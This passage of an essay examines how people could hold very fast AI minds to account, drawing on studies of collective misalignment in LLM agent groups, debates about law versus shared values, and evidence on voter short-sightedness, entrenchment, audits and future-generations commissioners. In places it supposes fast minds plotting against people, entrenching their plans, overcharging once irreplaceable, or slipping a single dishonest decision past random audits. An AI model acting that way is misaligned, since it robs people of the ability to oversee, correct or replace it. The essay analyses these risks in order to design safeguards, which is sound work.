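Interviewing one agent is a poor way to predict what a group of its copies will adopt. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models responded to every possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, which was sometimes the one its members had initially liked less. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and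 the words.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it was to overturn a convention once everyone had adopted it. They added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was between 21% and 25%.

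*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the game with twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. Of the seven whose tipping point Bin Tareaf could estimate, two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none matched the human range. In two others, even a committed minority of 40% failed to overturn the convention.

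Critics of the earlier study had objected that the models might just be reproducing human experiments in their training data. Bin Tareaf found a different problem, which was that every agent saw the list of names in the same order. Some groups agreed from the first exchange, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, most groups still agreed on a single name, but it took them 75 to 250 exchanges. Copies of one model evidently tend to pick the same names, which gives them an advantage in reaching agreement that a mixed group would lack.

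Some opinions can outlast the pressure that produced them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents two opposing opinions to choose from. At each step, one agent learned what all the others currently thought and stated its own view, with no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

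*P* = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, *β* is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias. If *β* is large enough and *h* small enough, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members are biased against. At *β* = 2, for example, this can happen even if agents would choose the other opinion up to 74% of the time when the group is evenly divided.

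In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 and changed its opinion on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, and the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. But 225 stubborn agents could not permanently turn a group against renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues found that lasting changes were possible for about 60% of opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

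These are simple games with nothing real at stake, and the agents were not thinking a thousand times faster than people. But the results suggest how little influence people might have on a society of fast minds. At that speed, and at one subjective minute per exchange, fast minds could complete 250 exchanges in 15 seconds. If they dealt with each other a thousand times for every exchange with a person, people would account for only 0.1% of their encounters, far below most of the tipping points. The town could add fast delegates that always used its own conventions, but anyone else with money for computers could do the same. Adding 33 copies to a group of 99 minds would make the copies a quarter of the total.

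### Which values last

If fast minds compete, the values that survive may be those that help them win. The writer Scott Alexander argued pessimistically in 2014 that when one competitor gives up something valuable to gain an advantage, the others have to give it up too or fall behind. Suppose two equally large groups of fast minds differ only in that one spends money on kindness to people, and so grows one percentage point more slowly per subjective year. If hardware kept up, the other group would outnumber it 22,000 to one after one calendar year.

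Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replies that competition has not reduced life to one ruthless winner. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet the ocean contains a huge variety of them. When one type becomes common, others do well by specialising against it. Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness, honour and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate defeat those that don't. On this view, moral rules are shortcuts for creatures that can't work out every time whether cheating would benefit them. A society of competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

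Millidge sets conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from working together, a memory of who has cheated, and limited computing power. A group of fast minds might meet most of them, but the town and the fast mind would not, since their power is unequal and the mind has far more time to look for cases where cheating would benefit it. So even if Millidge is right, fast minds could end up loyal and generous to one another without caring about people. Competition doesn't account for much of the kindness humans show to animals, so there is some hope that concern can extend further, though factory farms are evidence that it doesn't do so very reliably.

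*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* calls cultural evolution running on AI an existential risk. The prophecy in its title led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in the 1850s, and mass starvation followed. A belief that ruins the people who hold it usually has trouble spreading for long, but if AI systems carried the belief, it could ruin people and keep spreading.

Hanson worries that competition may be too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can correct the steering quickly enough. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, war or disease soon eliminated those with harmful customs. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, changes quickly and rarely faces a test that could destroy it. Hanson thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign that its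 norms have drifted in a harmful direction.

This argument could apply more strongly to fast minds. If a severe drought struck the reservoir every 20 calendar years, their customs for sharing water would go untested for 20,000 subjective years at a time. Rivalry between fast minds, by contrast, would test their customs constantly, so they might become very good at trading with each other while forgetting how to manage a drought. Hanson suggests that AI could add to the competition between cultures, but only if AIs were free to develop cultures independently of humans. That independence would make it harder for them to share norms with people.

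### Whether shared law is enough

Hanson also argues that people should worry less about whether artificial minds share their values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would care whether its people respected property and kept the peace, but not much about how its people answered surveys on values. He thinks the same applies to a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people. If robots use the same law with each other as with people, people could live comfortably on their savings.

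*Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to keep peace with strangers. These require each side to understand what the other will do, which demands much less than agreeing on what is good. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, also favours putting law first when deciding how AI should behave.

The retirement comparison leaves out why the country would go on protecting its pensioners. According to the abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), people value law partly because they can't process much information, are prone to favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. A mind without these limits has less reason to value it. The fast mind might need the town's goodwill while it depended on the town's pumps, but once it could build its own, something else would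 have to keep it within the law.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an answer that doesn't require the fast mind to need people. Law works because a large majority commits to defending whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a new majority without being reported and punished, and those who join have to consider that the new majority might rob them next.

Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, and the fast minds could seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each would become about 1% richer. If taking part raised a mind's own risk of losing everything by just over one percentage point, that mind would do better to leave people alone. The fast minds would have less to gain if people's share were smaller, so being relatively poor could offer people some protection.

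But the law would not protect anyone from a mind stronger than all the others combined, and a few very powerful minds could conspire more easily than millions could. If fast minds spent a subjective year planning a plot, people would have less than nine hours to discover it, so other fast minds would have to expose it.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* also warns against any obvious line between those the law protects and those it doesn't. If everyone expected the law to exclude humans, other minds could help rob them without fearing that they would be next. Separate legal systems would create such a line. The United States, for example, broke many of its hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, often without weakening its own citizens' property rights.

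This creates a problem for rules that take speed into account. Separate notice periods, courts or prison terms for fast minds could be fairer, but they would also make the division clearer. A single rule could avoid this by giving everyone notice of thirty calendar days or thirty subjective days, whichever was longer. Humans and faster minds would get thirty calendar days, while a mind running at half human speed would get sixty. A wide range of speeds would also make it harder to decide which minds counted as fast.

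Shared law therefore does more than Hanson's critics might expect, provided that fast minds need it to protect themselves from each other. But it can't fully replace shared values, because fast minds that controlled the legislature could amend the law and take the town's water legally.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, the majority that had agreed to a law would be gone. He rounded the figure to 19 years and proposed that every law and constitution expire after that time. He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions and corruption could prevent people from using it.

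Madison replied that if a government kept expiring, it would lose the respect that comes with age, and property would become insecure as each expiry date approached. He also pointed out that one generation may borrow for improvements that benefit the next.

Jefferson's figure depends on how long people live, so it gives no expiry date for a mind that never dies. The change budget could set one instead. If a mind lost 0.1% of its remaining original opinions each subjective year, half would be gone after 693 years, or just over eight calendar months for the fast mind. By Jefferson's reasoning, the mind that signed the agreement would then no longer be there to consent to it.

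A charter renewed every 20 calendar years would bind the fast mind for 20,000 subjective years. Renewing it every 20 subjective years would give the town a new charter every 7.3 days. A compromise hardly helps, because the geometric mean of the two intervals, about seven and a half months, is too short for most towns and lasts 632 subjective years for the mind.

Frequent renewal also creates more chances to lose protections. Suppose each renewal has a 2% chance of dropping the clause that guarantees the town drinking water. The clause has a 36% chance of lasting a thousand years if renewals happen every 20 years, but the same chance of lasting just one year if they happen every 7.3 days.

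### Layers that change at different rates

In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), the writer Stewart Brand described a healthy civilisation as six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People try things out in the fast layers, while the slow ones preserve what works and keep the rest stable. Sandberg makes a similar point about constitutions, which change slowly beneath laws, policies, social norms and fashions. Each layer can regulate the next unless their speeds differ too much. Sandberg suggests that such a mismatch may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial products.

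A fast mind would put the layers out of order. If its deepest cultural traditions took a century of its own time to change, they would change in about five weeks by the clock, faster than most human fashions. To keep human decisions in the slowest layer, the town would need several more layers between its charter and the mind's daily business. The gap would be covered if each layer changed ten times as fast as the next slower one.

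| Part of the agreement | Renewed every | Time for the fast mind | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, stating what the agreement protects | 20 years | 20,000 years | The town's voters and the mind |
| Main rules, such as each side's share | 2 years | 2,000 years | The council and the mind |
| Regulations, such as what counts as waste | 73 days | 200 years | Officials, with a right of appeal |
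| Operating details, such as pump schedules | 7.3 days | 20 years | The mind and the town's fast delegate |

This arrangement would let the mind correct a bad pump schedule without waiting for a referendum. But the mind would still have to follow an outdated charter for 20,000 years, so it would need a way to request an early review. The town could allow one request a year, enough to deal with emergencies without overwhelming the council with proposals.

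Changes in the fast layers could also gradually weaken the slow ones. A thousand weekly revisions would take place between one charter and the next. If each cut the town's guaranteed minimum of water by 0.1%, only 37% of it would be left, though each cut would have seemed too small to argue about. The charter should limit the *total* change since its last renewal, perhaps to 5%, and require voters to approve anything further, because a limit on each revision wouldn't prevent this gradual loss. At 0.1% a week, the revisions would reach the 5% limit in about a year.

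### Fixed principles and mutual consent

Another option is to fix a few principles permanently and let everything else change. "Everyone in the town must have enough safe water to drink" could stay useful for centuries, while a promise of 50 litres a day from a particular pipe might not. But broad wording leaves more room for interpretations to drift. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, when American courts still sentenced people to flogging. Judges have disagreed ever since about whether the phrase's meaning should change with public attitudes.

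The town could make drift easier to spot by attaching worked examples to each principle. It might record that the rule against waste allows a fountain in the square but not a leaking canal. Every few months, it could ask the fast mind to judge the same cases again. If the mind agreed, the town could also keep a paused copy of it from the day of the signing and wake the copy to ask what the words had meant. The copy wouldn't know about later discoveries, so its answer should count as evidence of the original meaning but shouldn't block improvements.

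Requiring both sides to consent to each renewal would prevent either from imposing new terms alone. But if the charter lapsed whenever they couldn't agree, the side that needed it less could demand almost anything. In the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 3 a year from cooperation and 1 without it. If the fast mind found another source of water and could get 2.9 on its own, it would lose only 0.1 a year by refusing to renew, while the town would lose 2. Both sides would also have less incentive to keep the rules as a known expiry date approached.

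If the old charter stayed in force instead, neither side could use the deadline as a threat, but whichever side benefited from an outdated rule could block its removal forever. The long-range planner could negotiate one favourable clause and defend it for a thousand years.

The best default probably differs between parts of the agreement. Basic protections, such as drinking water and the ban on poisoning the reservoir, should continue until both sides agree to change them. If the two sides can't agree on shares and prices, those terms should lapse and a neutral arbitrator should set temporary ones. The planner would then have to justify its favourable clause to every new generation, and the fast mind couldn't threaten the town's drinking water to get a better price.

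## How far ahead elected governments look

A charter that the town renewed every 20 years would depend, between renewals, on councillors who face election every four years. They have the most reason to look after it if voters reward them for doing so.

People often judge a government by its results so far instead of its promises, a habit called retrospective voting. In a 1986 model by the political scientist John Ferejohn, voters can see results but not how hard an official has worked, so they set a standard and re-elect the official only if the results meet it. The official makes the effort if they value another term more than avoiding the work. Dal Bó and Rossi (2008) write in *Term Length and Political Performance* that this model and an earlier one by Robert Barro imply that more frequent elections make politicians work harder.

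The standard can only cover results that voters see before they vote. Suppose a councillor can pay for a fountain that opens next summer or for repairs to a part of the dam that would otherwise fail in 30 years. If the councillor cares only about results that arrive while they are in office, the risk of losing an election adds to their discount rate, as any other hazard would. The table assumes that the next election is four years away and that the councillor would discount at 2% without that risk.

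| When the result arrives | Weight a person discounting at 2% gives it | Councillor with a 50% chance of winning each election | Councillor with a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| In 5 years | 90% | 45% | 23% |
| In 10 years | 82% | 20% | 5% |
| In 30 years | 55% | 0.4% | 0.003% |

Such a councillor would also be a poor negotiator. A 25% chance of re-election every four years amounts to an average hazard of about 35% a year. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, if this councillor bargained for the town, the share going to a planner with a 5% yearly risk of replacement would rise from 29% to 88%. Real politicians also care about their reputations and their parties, and may care about the town, so the table shows an extreme case.

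### Votes for relief, none for prevention

Natural disasters are a good test of what voters reward, because presidents don't control when they happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

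Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no measurable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness each year.

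Preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49 million. That is $7.37 saved for every dollar spent. Flood defences keep working beyond that cycle but wear out, so Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which brought the total saving to about $15 per dollar. This is an average for the projects the government chose. If it chose the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less.

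The paper's tests found little sign of simple impatience, despite its title. If voters were impatient or forgetful, they should have rewarded spending just before an election more than spending two years earlier, but they didn't. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about whom to thank is unlikely to explain why preparedness spending won no votes. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if they were paid directly for it. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, add that a difference of two years may be too small to show how voters feel about delays of decades.

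A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. At the reservoir, a councillor who stopped the long-range planner from weakening the dam might prevent a disaster two centuries away, but no voter would ever see the benefit.

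### Longer terms in Argentina

Giving politicians longer terms might help them look further ahead, although Ferejohn's model suggests it would also make them lazier. A lottery in Argentina provided an unusually good test. When democracy returned in December 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once, but the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so a public lottery gave half the members two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) compares the two groups over the two years when both served.

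The members with longer terms worked harder. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports that they attended 57% of committee sessions, compared with 51% for the others, and got nearly twice as many of their bills passed. They scored a modest 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of six measures of effort. In 2001, a similar lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years, and longer terms raised effort by 0.46 standard deviations.

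Campaigning doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the lower house, the gap was no wider in the second year, when the two-year members faced re-election. Six-year senators also did more than four-year senators in their first two years, when neither group was campaigning. Dal Bó and Rossi think legislators treat their work as an investment. A bill took an average of 327 days to pass, and only a quarter of the lower house members won re-election, so a two-year member could easily be gone before the work produced results. Members in safer positions on their party's list, who could expect to stay anyway, responded less to the length of their term. Titiunik (2016) studied similar lotteries in three US state senates, and Dal Bó and Rossi note that Titiunik's earlier results from Arkansas and Texas were consistent with theirs.

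Even a diligent legislator can spend six years on bills that will please voters at the next election rather than looking further ahead. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reviewed proposals to extend parliamentary terms to as much as 15 years in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA with contributors from the Grantham Research Institute in London. They found no evidence that longer terms would automatically make laws more far-sighted. Voters would also have to wait longer to remove a bad representative.

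The report points to other causes of short-term thinking. Two-party systems seem more prone to it than systems where parties have to form coalitions. A change of government can also undo a long-term policy. The United States, for example, joined or left the Paris climate agreement four times between 2016 and 2026. British MPs are less willing to argue for cutting carbon emissions when they could lose votes by doing so. They may be too cautious, because the Tyndall Centre's *Public seminar on politician and public support for decarbonisation* (2026) reports that they consistently underestimate public support for the country's net-zero target.

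### When people vote for strangers in the future

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested how people treat the future when they can vote on it directly in *Cooperating with the future*. Groups of five played one after another, each representing a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the players took 50 or less between them; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and later players could not reward earlier ones for their restraint.

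When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools survived the first generation, and none lasted until the fourth. In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived every generation.

Most of the difference comes from how many cooperative players the pool needs to survive. Suppose cooperative players always choose 10 units and the rest always choose 20. Without a vote, all five players have to be cooperative, and if each has a 68% chance of being so, the pool has a 15% chance of surviving. With a median vote, three are enough, which raises the chance to 81%. Voting also reassured people that nobody could take advantage of their restraint, and the share of cooperative players rose to 88%, which brings the pool's chance of surviving a generation to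 99%.

The vote has to bind everyone. In a third version, three players followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' decisions. Only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. The town's voters might agree to save water for the next century, but this would achieve little if the fast mind could ignore the limit.

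The game was also much simpler than politics. Players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and the vote took effect at once, so they didn't have to believe a forecast or trust a politician. The result shows that many people will give something up for future strangers when they have no doubts of that kind.

### Rulers who expect to stay

A ruler who never faces an election might find it easier to plan ahead. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a selfish ruler has reason to invest if they expect to stay in power. He compared roving bandits, who take everything they can carry, with a bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year. The settled bandit gains more by leaving people enough to plant next year's crop, and by paying for roads and irrigation that increase the harvest.

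Suppose a ruler collects 5 a year in tax from an orchard, half of what it earns, but could seize it and sell the timber for 60. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay for more than 12 years will leave the trees standing, while one who fears a coup next year will cut them down. A dictator who fears losing power can therefore be more short-sighted than an elected council. Even a secure dictator will invest too little. A ruler who takes half of all income gets only half the benefit of an irrigation canal, so will pay for it only if it is worth at least twice its cost. Under Olson's argument, the ruler also has no reason to protect people or places that bring in no revenue.

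China is the usual example of successful long-term planning without elections. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* suggests that China's ability to plan 50 years ahead may explain its success in building infrastructure and reducing poverty. The same essay warns that a government nobody can vote out can also go 50 years without correcting its mistakes.

Comparisons across many countries show no clear advantage for autocracies. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% over 25 years. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and corruption. That is only a correlation, and their energy index also measures how secure and affordable energy is today.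 Averchenkova and colleagues found no evidence that autocracies use their greater control to benefit the future. None of this evidence covers a period close to the thousand years the long-range planner might rule.

### Why governments tie their own hands

Even a patient government may be unable to keep to a long-term plan. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes, and people who foresee this won't believe the announcement.

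One of their examples was building on a flood plain. Suppose a town announces that it will never build a levee to protect houses there. If people build houses anyway, a levee would cost the town 10 and prevent 30 of damage, so the town will build it after all. Knowing this, people move in even if living by the river is worth only 6 to them. Together, the town and its residents end up 4 worse off than if everyone had believed the announcement. Impatience doesn't cause this problem, and the long-range planner would have it too if its neighbours could predict that it would give in.

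Inflation works in a similar way. Once employers and workers have agreed on wages, a government can boost employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. But employers and workers learn to expect this and agree on higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The best-known remedy is central bank independence, which lets the central bank set interest rates without taking orders from ministers.

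Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993, using data from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Inflation was about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, where central banks were more independent, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand. But as the economist Adam Posen argued, a country where powerful groups oppose inflation may both keep prices stable and choose an independent central bank, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of independence itself.

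A law making the central bank independent may also have little effect if the government ignores its spirit. In 1992, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, inflation had little to do with the central bank's legal independence but was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Real independence doesn't guarantee low inflation either, since inflation rose above 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area that year.

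Control of inflation is also unusually easy to hand over to an independent body, because most people agree on roughly what the target should be and new figures come out every month. No one can measure now how much water the reservoir will hold in 300 years.

### Impatience, uncertainty and distrust

Voters may oppose a long-term policy because they are impatient, because they doubt it will work, or because they expect a later government to abandon it. In two survey waves in 2008, Jacobs and Matthews asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a funding crisis in Social Security, the public pension system. They told some people that the crisis would otherwise come in 5 years and others that it would come in 40. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they report that support was nearly 20% higher among people told it was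 5 years away.

The gap shrank when the researchers assured people that the reform would be easy to carry out, and the delay mattered only to those with little trust in government. They found little sign that people were impatient or worried about dying before the benefits arrived. Their *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017) connects this distrust to time inconsistency. A voter who expects politicians to spend the money on something else may simply understand the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

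Distrust can look exactly like impatience, because the risk that a promise will be broken grows with the wait. If that risk is 2% a year, a benefit due in 5 years has about a 90% chance of arriving, and one due in 40 years has about a 45% chance. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey questions tend to mix attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk.

Evidence on trust from other countries is less clear. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (Christensen and Rapeli, 2021) found only a slight preference for quicker results in Finland, and people's trust in politics made no difference to it. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) asked 2,405 people in the UK to choose between policies that would save lives at different times. Those aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would pay off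 in 50 years than one that would pay off within 10. But support didn't drop especially sharply when the payoff came after people expected to be dead, so selfishness is an unlikely explanation.

The number of lives saved mattered more than the delay, and people generally preferred a larger benefit later to a smaller one sooner. This doesn't require much patience when the difference is large enough. Anyone who discounts future lives at less than about 5.3% a year would prefer saving 100,000 lives a century from now to saving 500 today.

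None of these studies can show exactly how much each cause contributes to voters' short-sightedness. Impatience probably accounts for the smaller part of it. In the American experiment, most of the effect of delay came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work and distrust that politicians would stick to it, but the Finnish result suggests that the role of distrust varies between countries. Politicians add short-sightedness of their own when they expect to leave office before a policy pays off, or when they underestimate what voters would accept.

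Reducing distrust may therefore do more good than urging people to be patient. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a particular purpose, and when their local government would oversee the project instead of Congress. The town could put money for the dam in a protected fund. But even a 1% yearly risk of being raided would leave the fund only a 13% chance of surviving 200 years, so perfectly patient voters might still have good reason to refuse to pay.

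## Holding a planner of centuries to account

A thousand-year plan has to outlast 250 four-year terms of office. If each government has a 99% chance of keeping the plan, the plan has an 8% chance of reaching the end (0.99^250). If each government has a 99.9% chance of keeping it, that figure is 78%.

| Chance that each government keeps the plan | Chance it lasts 40 years | Chance it lasts 200 years | Chance it lasts 1,000 years |
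|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 4 in a trillion |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

These figures treat each government's decision as independent. But a plan that has lasted a century may be safer than a new one, because people have built houses that depend on it.

Suppose the long-range planner proposes an embankment to protect the town from a flood that comes, on average, once in a thousand years and would do $500 million of damage. The embankment takes 40 years to finish and costs $200,000 a year, first to build and then to maintain. Once complete, it prevents an average of $500,000 of damage a year. For townspeople who discount at 2%, the benefits are worth $11.2 million today and the costs $10 million, so they should build it. But if each government has a 1% chance of abandoning the embankment, after which it protects nobody, the benefits barely exceed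 the costs. If the chance is 2%, the town would do better not to start.

### Why a patient planner wants a lock

Removing that 1% risk would be worth about $1.1 million to the town. If the planner put the same dollar value on the town's safety but used its own discount rate, removing the risk would be worth about $2.9 billion to the planner. The planner therefore has a very strong reason to want its decisions entrenched, meaning hard for later decision-makers to reverse. Accountability is the power of those affected to demand reasons from a decision-maker and to sanction or replace it. A town that can't reverse the planner's decisions has lost most of that power, even if it can still ask for reasons.

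A lock protects bad plans as well as good ones. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance in each term that the river changes course, or the town moves, so that the embankment does more harm than good. The chance of this happening within a thousand years is 71%. If it did, a perfectly entrenched embankment would still be standing, and the town would still be paying for it.

Hungary shows how much can depend on the exact majority needed to change entrenched laws. The Fidesz government, which took office in 2010, wrote a new constitution and put many matters into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, the TISZA party has now begun to dismantle the mechanisms that entrenched Fidesz's influence. It could do so because it had won two-thirds of the seats. With a slightly smaller victory, it would have had to govern under rules its voters had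 just rejected.

A delay is a milder kind of lock. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. If the town applied this rule to the embankment, and one in ten new councils confirmed a predecessor's vote to abandon it, the risk of abandonment per term would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The plan's chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from 8% to 78%. A lasting majority could still end it within two elections.

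### Four thousand years between elections

Elections are too rare to hold the fast mind to account. It acts for 4,000 subjective years between elections, and each voter then has a single vote to judge everything it did.

They may not be able to find out what that was. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, uses the term "unauditable authority" for AI decisions too numerous, opaque or hard to access for existing oversight to handle. It also warns that a million polite, rule-abiding submissions could overwhelm a public agency even though none is harmful. Better behaviour by the AI wouldn't solve this, because the problem is the volume.

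Random checks help when the mind makes too many decisions for anyone to review them all. At 10,000 decisions a day, it makes 14.6 million in a four-year term. Suppose auditors pick 20 a day at random and examine them properly. If one decision in 10,000 is a breach, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one before the election. But if the mind needs only one dishonest decision to get what it wants, their chance of finding it is one in 500. Audits therefore suit routine business, but the town still has to require advance consent for anything irreversible.

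### Milestones and sunset clauses

Voters can't wait a thousand years to judge the embankment, but they can check how many metres the planner has built so far and what each metre cost. They can also test its forecasts. If the planner says the river has a 10% chance of passing a certain mark each year, the river should pass that mark in about four years out of 40.

The best milestones bring some benefit of their own. Suppose the planner protected one neighbourhood at a time, so that each term's work provided a tenth of the final protection. Even with a 2% risk of abandonment per term, the benefits would then be worth $12 million and the costs $8 million. The town would have good reason to start a plan it should otherwise refuse.

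Wales has set national milestones towards seven goals for 2050. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that public bodies don't have to take account of the milestones when they monitor their own progress. It also found that they set objectives over periods ranging from under five years to more than ten, which makes the results hard to compare. One council complained that it spent nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing the next assessment and plan. A planner could also meet every milestone for height while neglecting the foundations, so the town would need an engineer free to dig anywhere.

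A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which puts the burden on those who want to continue it. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Sixteen of the surveillance powers that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date guarantees a decision, but the decision may owe more to the politics of that year than to how well the law has worked.

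A careless sunset clause could be worse for the embankment than no clause at all. If the whole plan lapsed in year 20, the town would have paid for half an embankment. The clause should end the planner's authority to build more, while a separate fund pays to maintain what the planner has already built.

### Mandates the town can take back

The town could delegate the work under a narrow mandate, much as governments let central banks set interest rates. The planner might control the embankment's design and a budget of $200,000 a year, but have no say over housing or the police. The council could dismiss it at any time.

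Dismissal works as a threat only while the town can manage without the planner. If replacing it would cost $3 million, then at 2% interest the planner could overcharge by $60,000 a year before the town would gain by replacing it. If replacing it came to cost $30 million because nobody else understood the pumps, the planner could overcharge by $600,000 a year, which is more than the embankment saves. The town would need to keep its own drawings, train its own engineers, and let them run the system now and then.

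The threat of dismissal can also weaken the long-term planning that made the planner useful. If the planner cares only about results that arrive while it is in charge, a 1% yearly chance of dismissal means it gives a flood 200 years away a weight of 13% instead of 98%. If it cares about the town no matter who is in charge, the threat doesn't shorten its horizon, but the planner has the strongest reason to entrench its plan before it is dismissed.

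### Guardians for future generations

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for people who aren't yet born. The best known is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, whose office dates from a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body and make recommendations. The body must take part and reply, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

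This has sometimes been enough. Averchenkova and colleagues describe how the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The Welsh government dropped it in 2019, and the first minister confirmed that the law had been instrumental in the decision. But the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee reported that commissioners had used their power to investigate only twice in ten years, and critics complained of the law's "lack of teeth". Ministers also control the commissioner's budget, and an accounting rule stops the office from saving up for investigations. The committee wanted parliament to take over the funding, and asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner go to court.

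*Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales for the government formed after the May 2026 election, reports that 22% of the commissioner's latest recommendations have been adopted and another 30% accepted. It also reports that many of the national goals remain off track. The new government has promised to review the law.

Israel and Hungary gave their guardians more power, including the ability to delay decisions and take legal action. Israel abolished its office after one term. Hungary's parliament had created its office almost unanimously. The first holder, Sándor Fülöp, recalls in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016) that he handled about 200 substantial cases a year. Under the 2011 constitution, a single commissioner replaced four, and the guardian became a deputy. Fülöp says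 there was an attempt to abolish the office altogether, and that support from hundreds of civil groups and from religious organisations saved the deputy's post.

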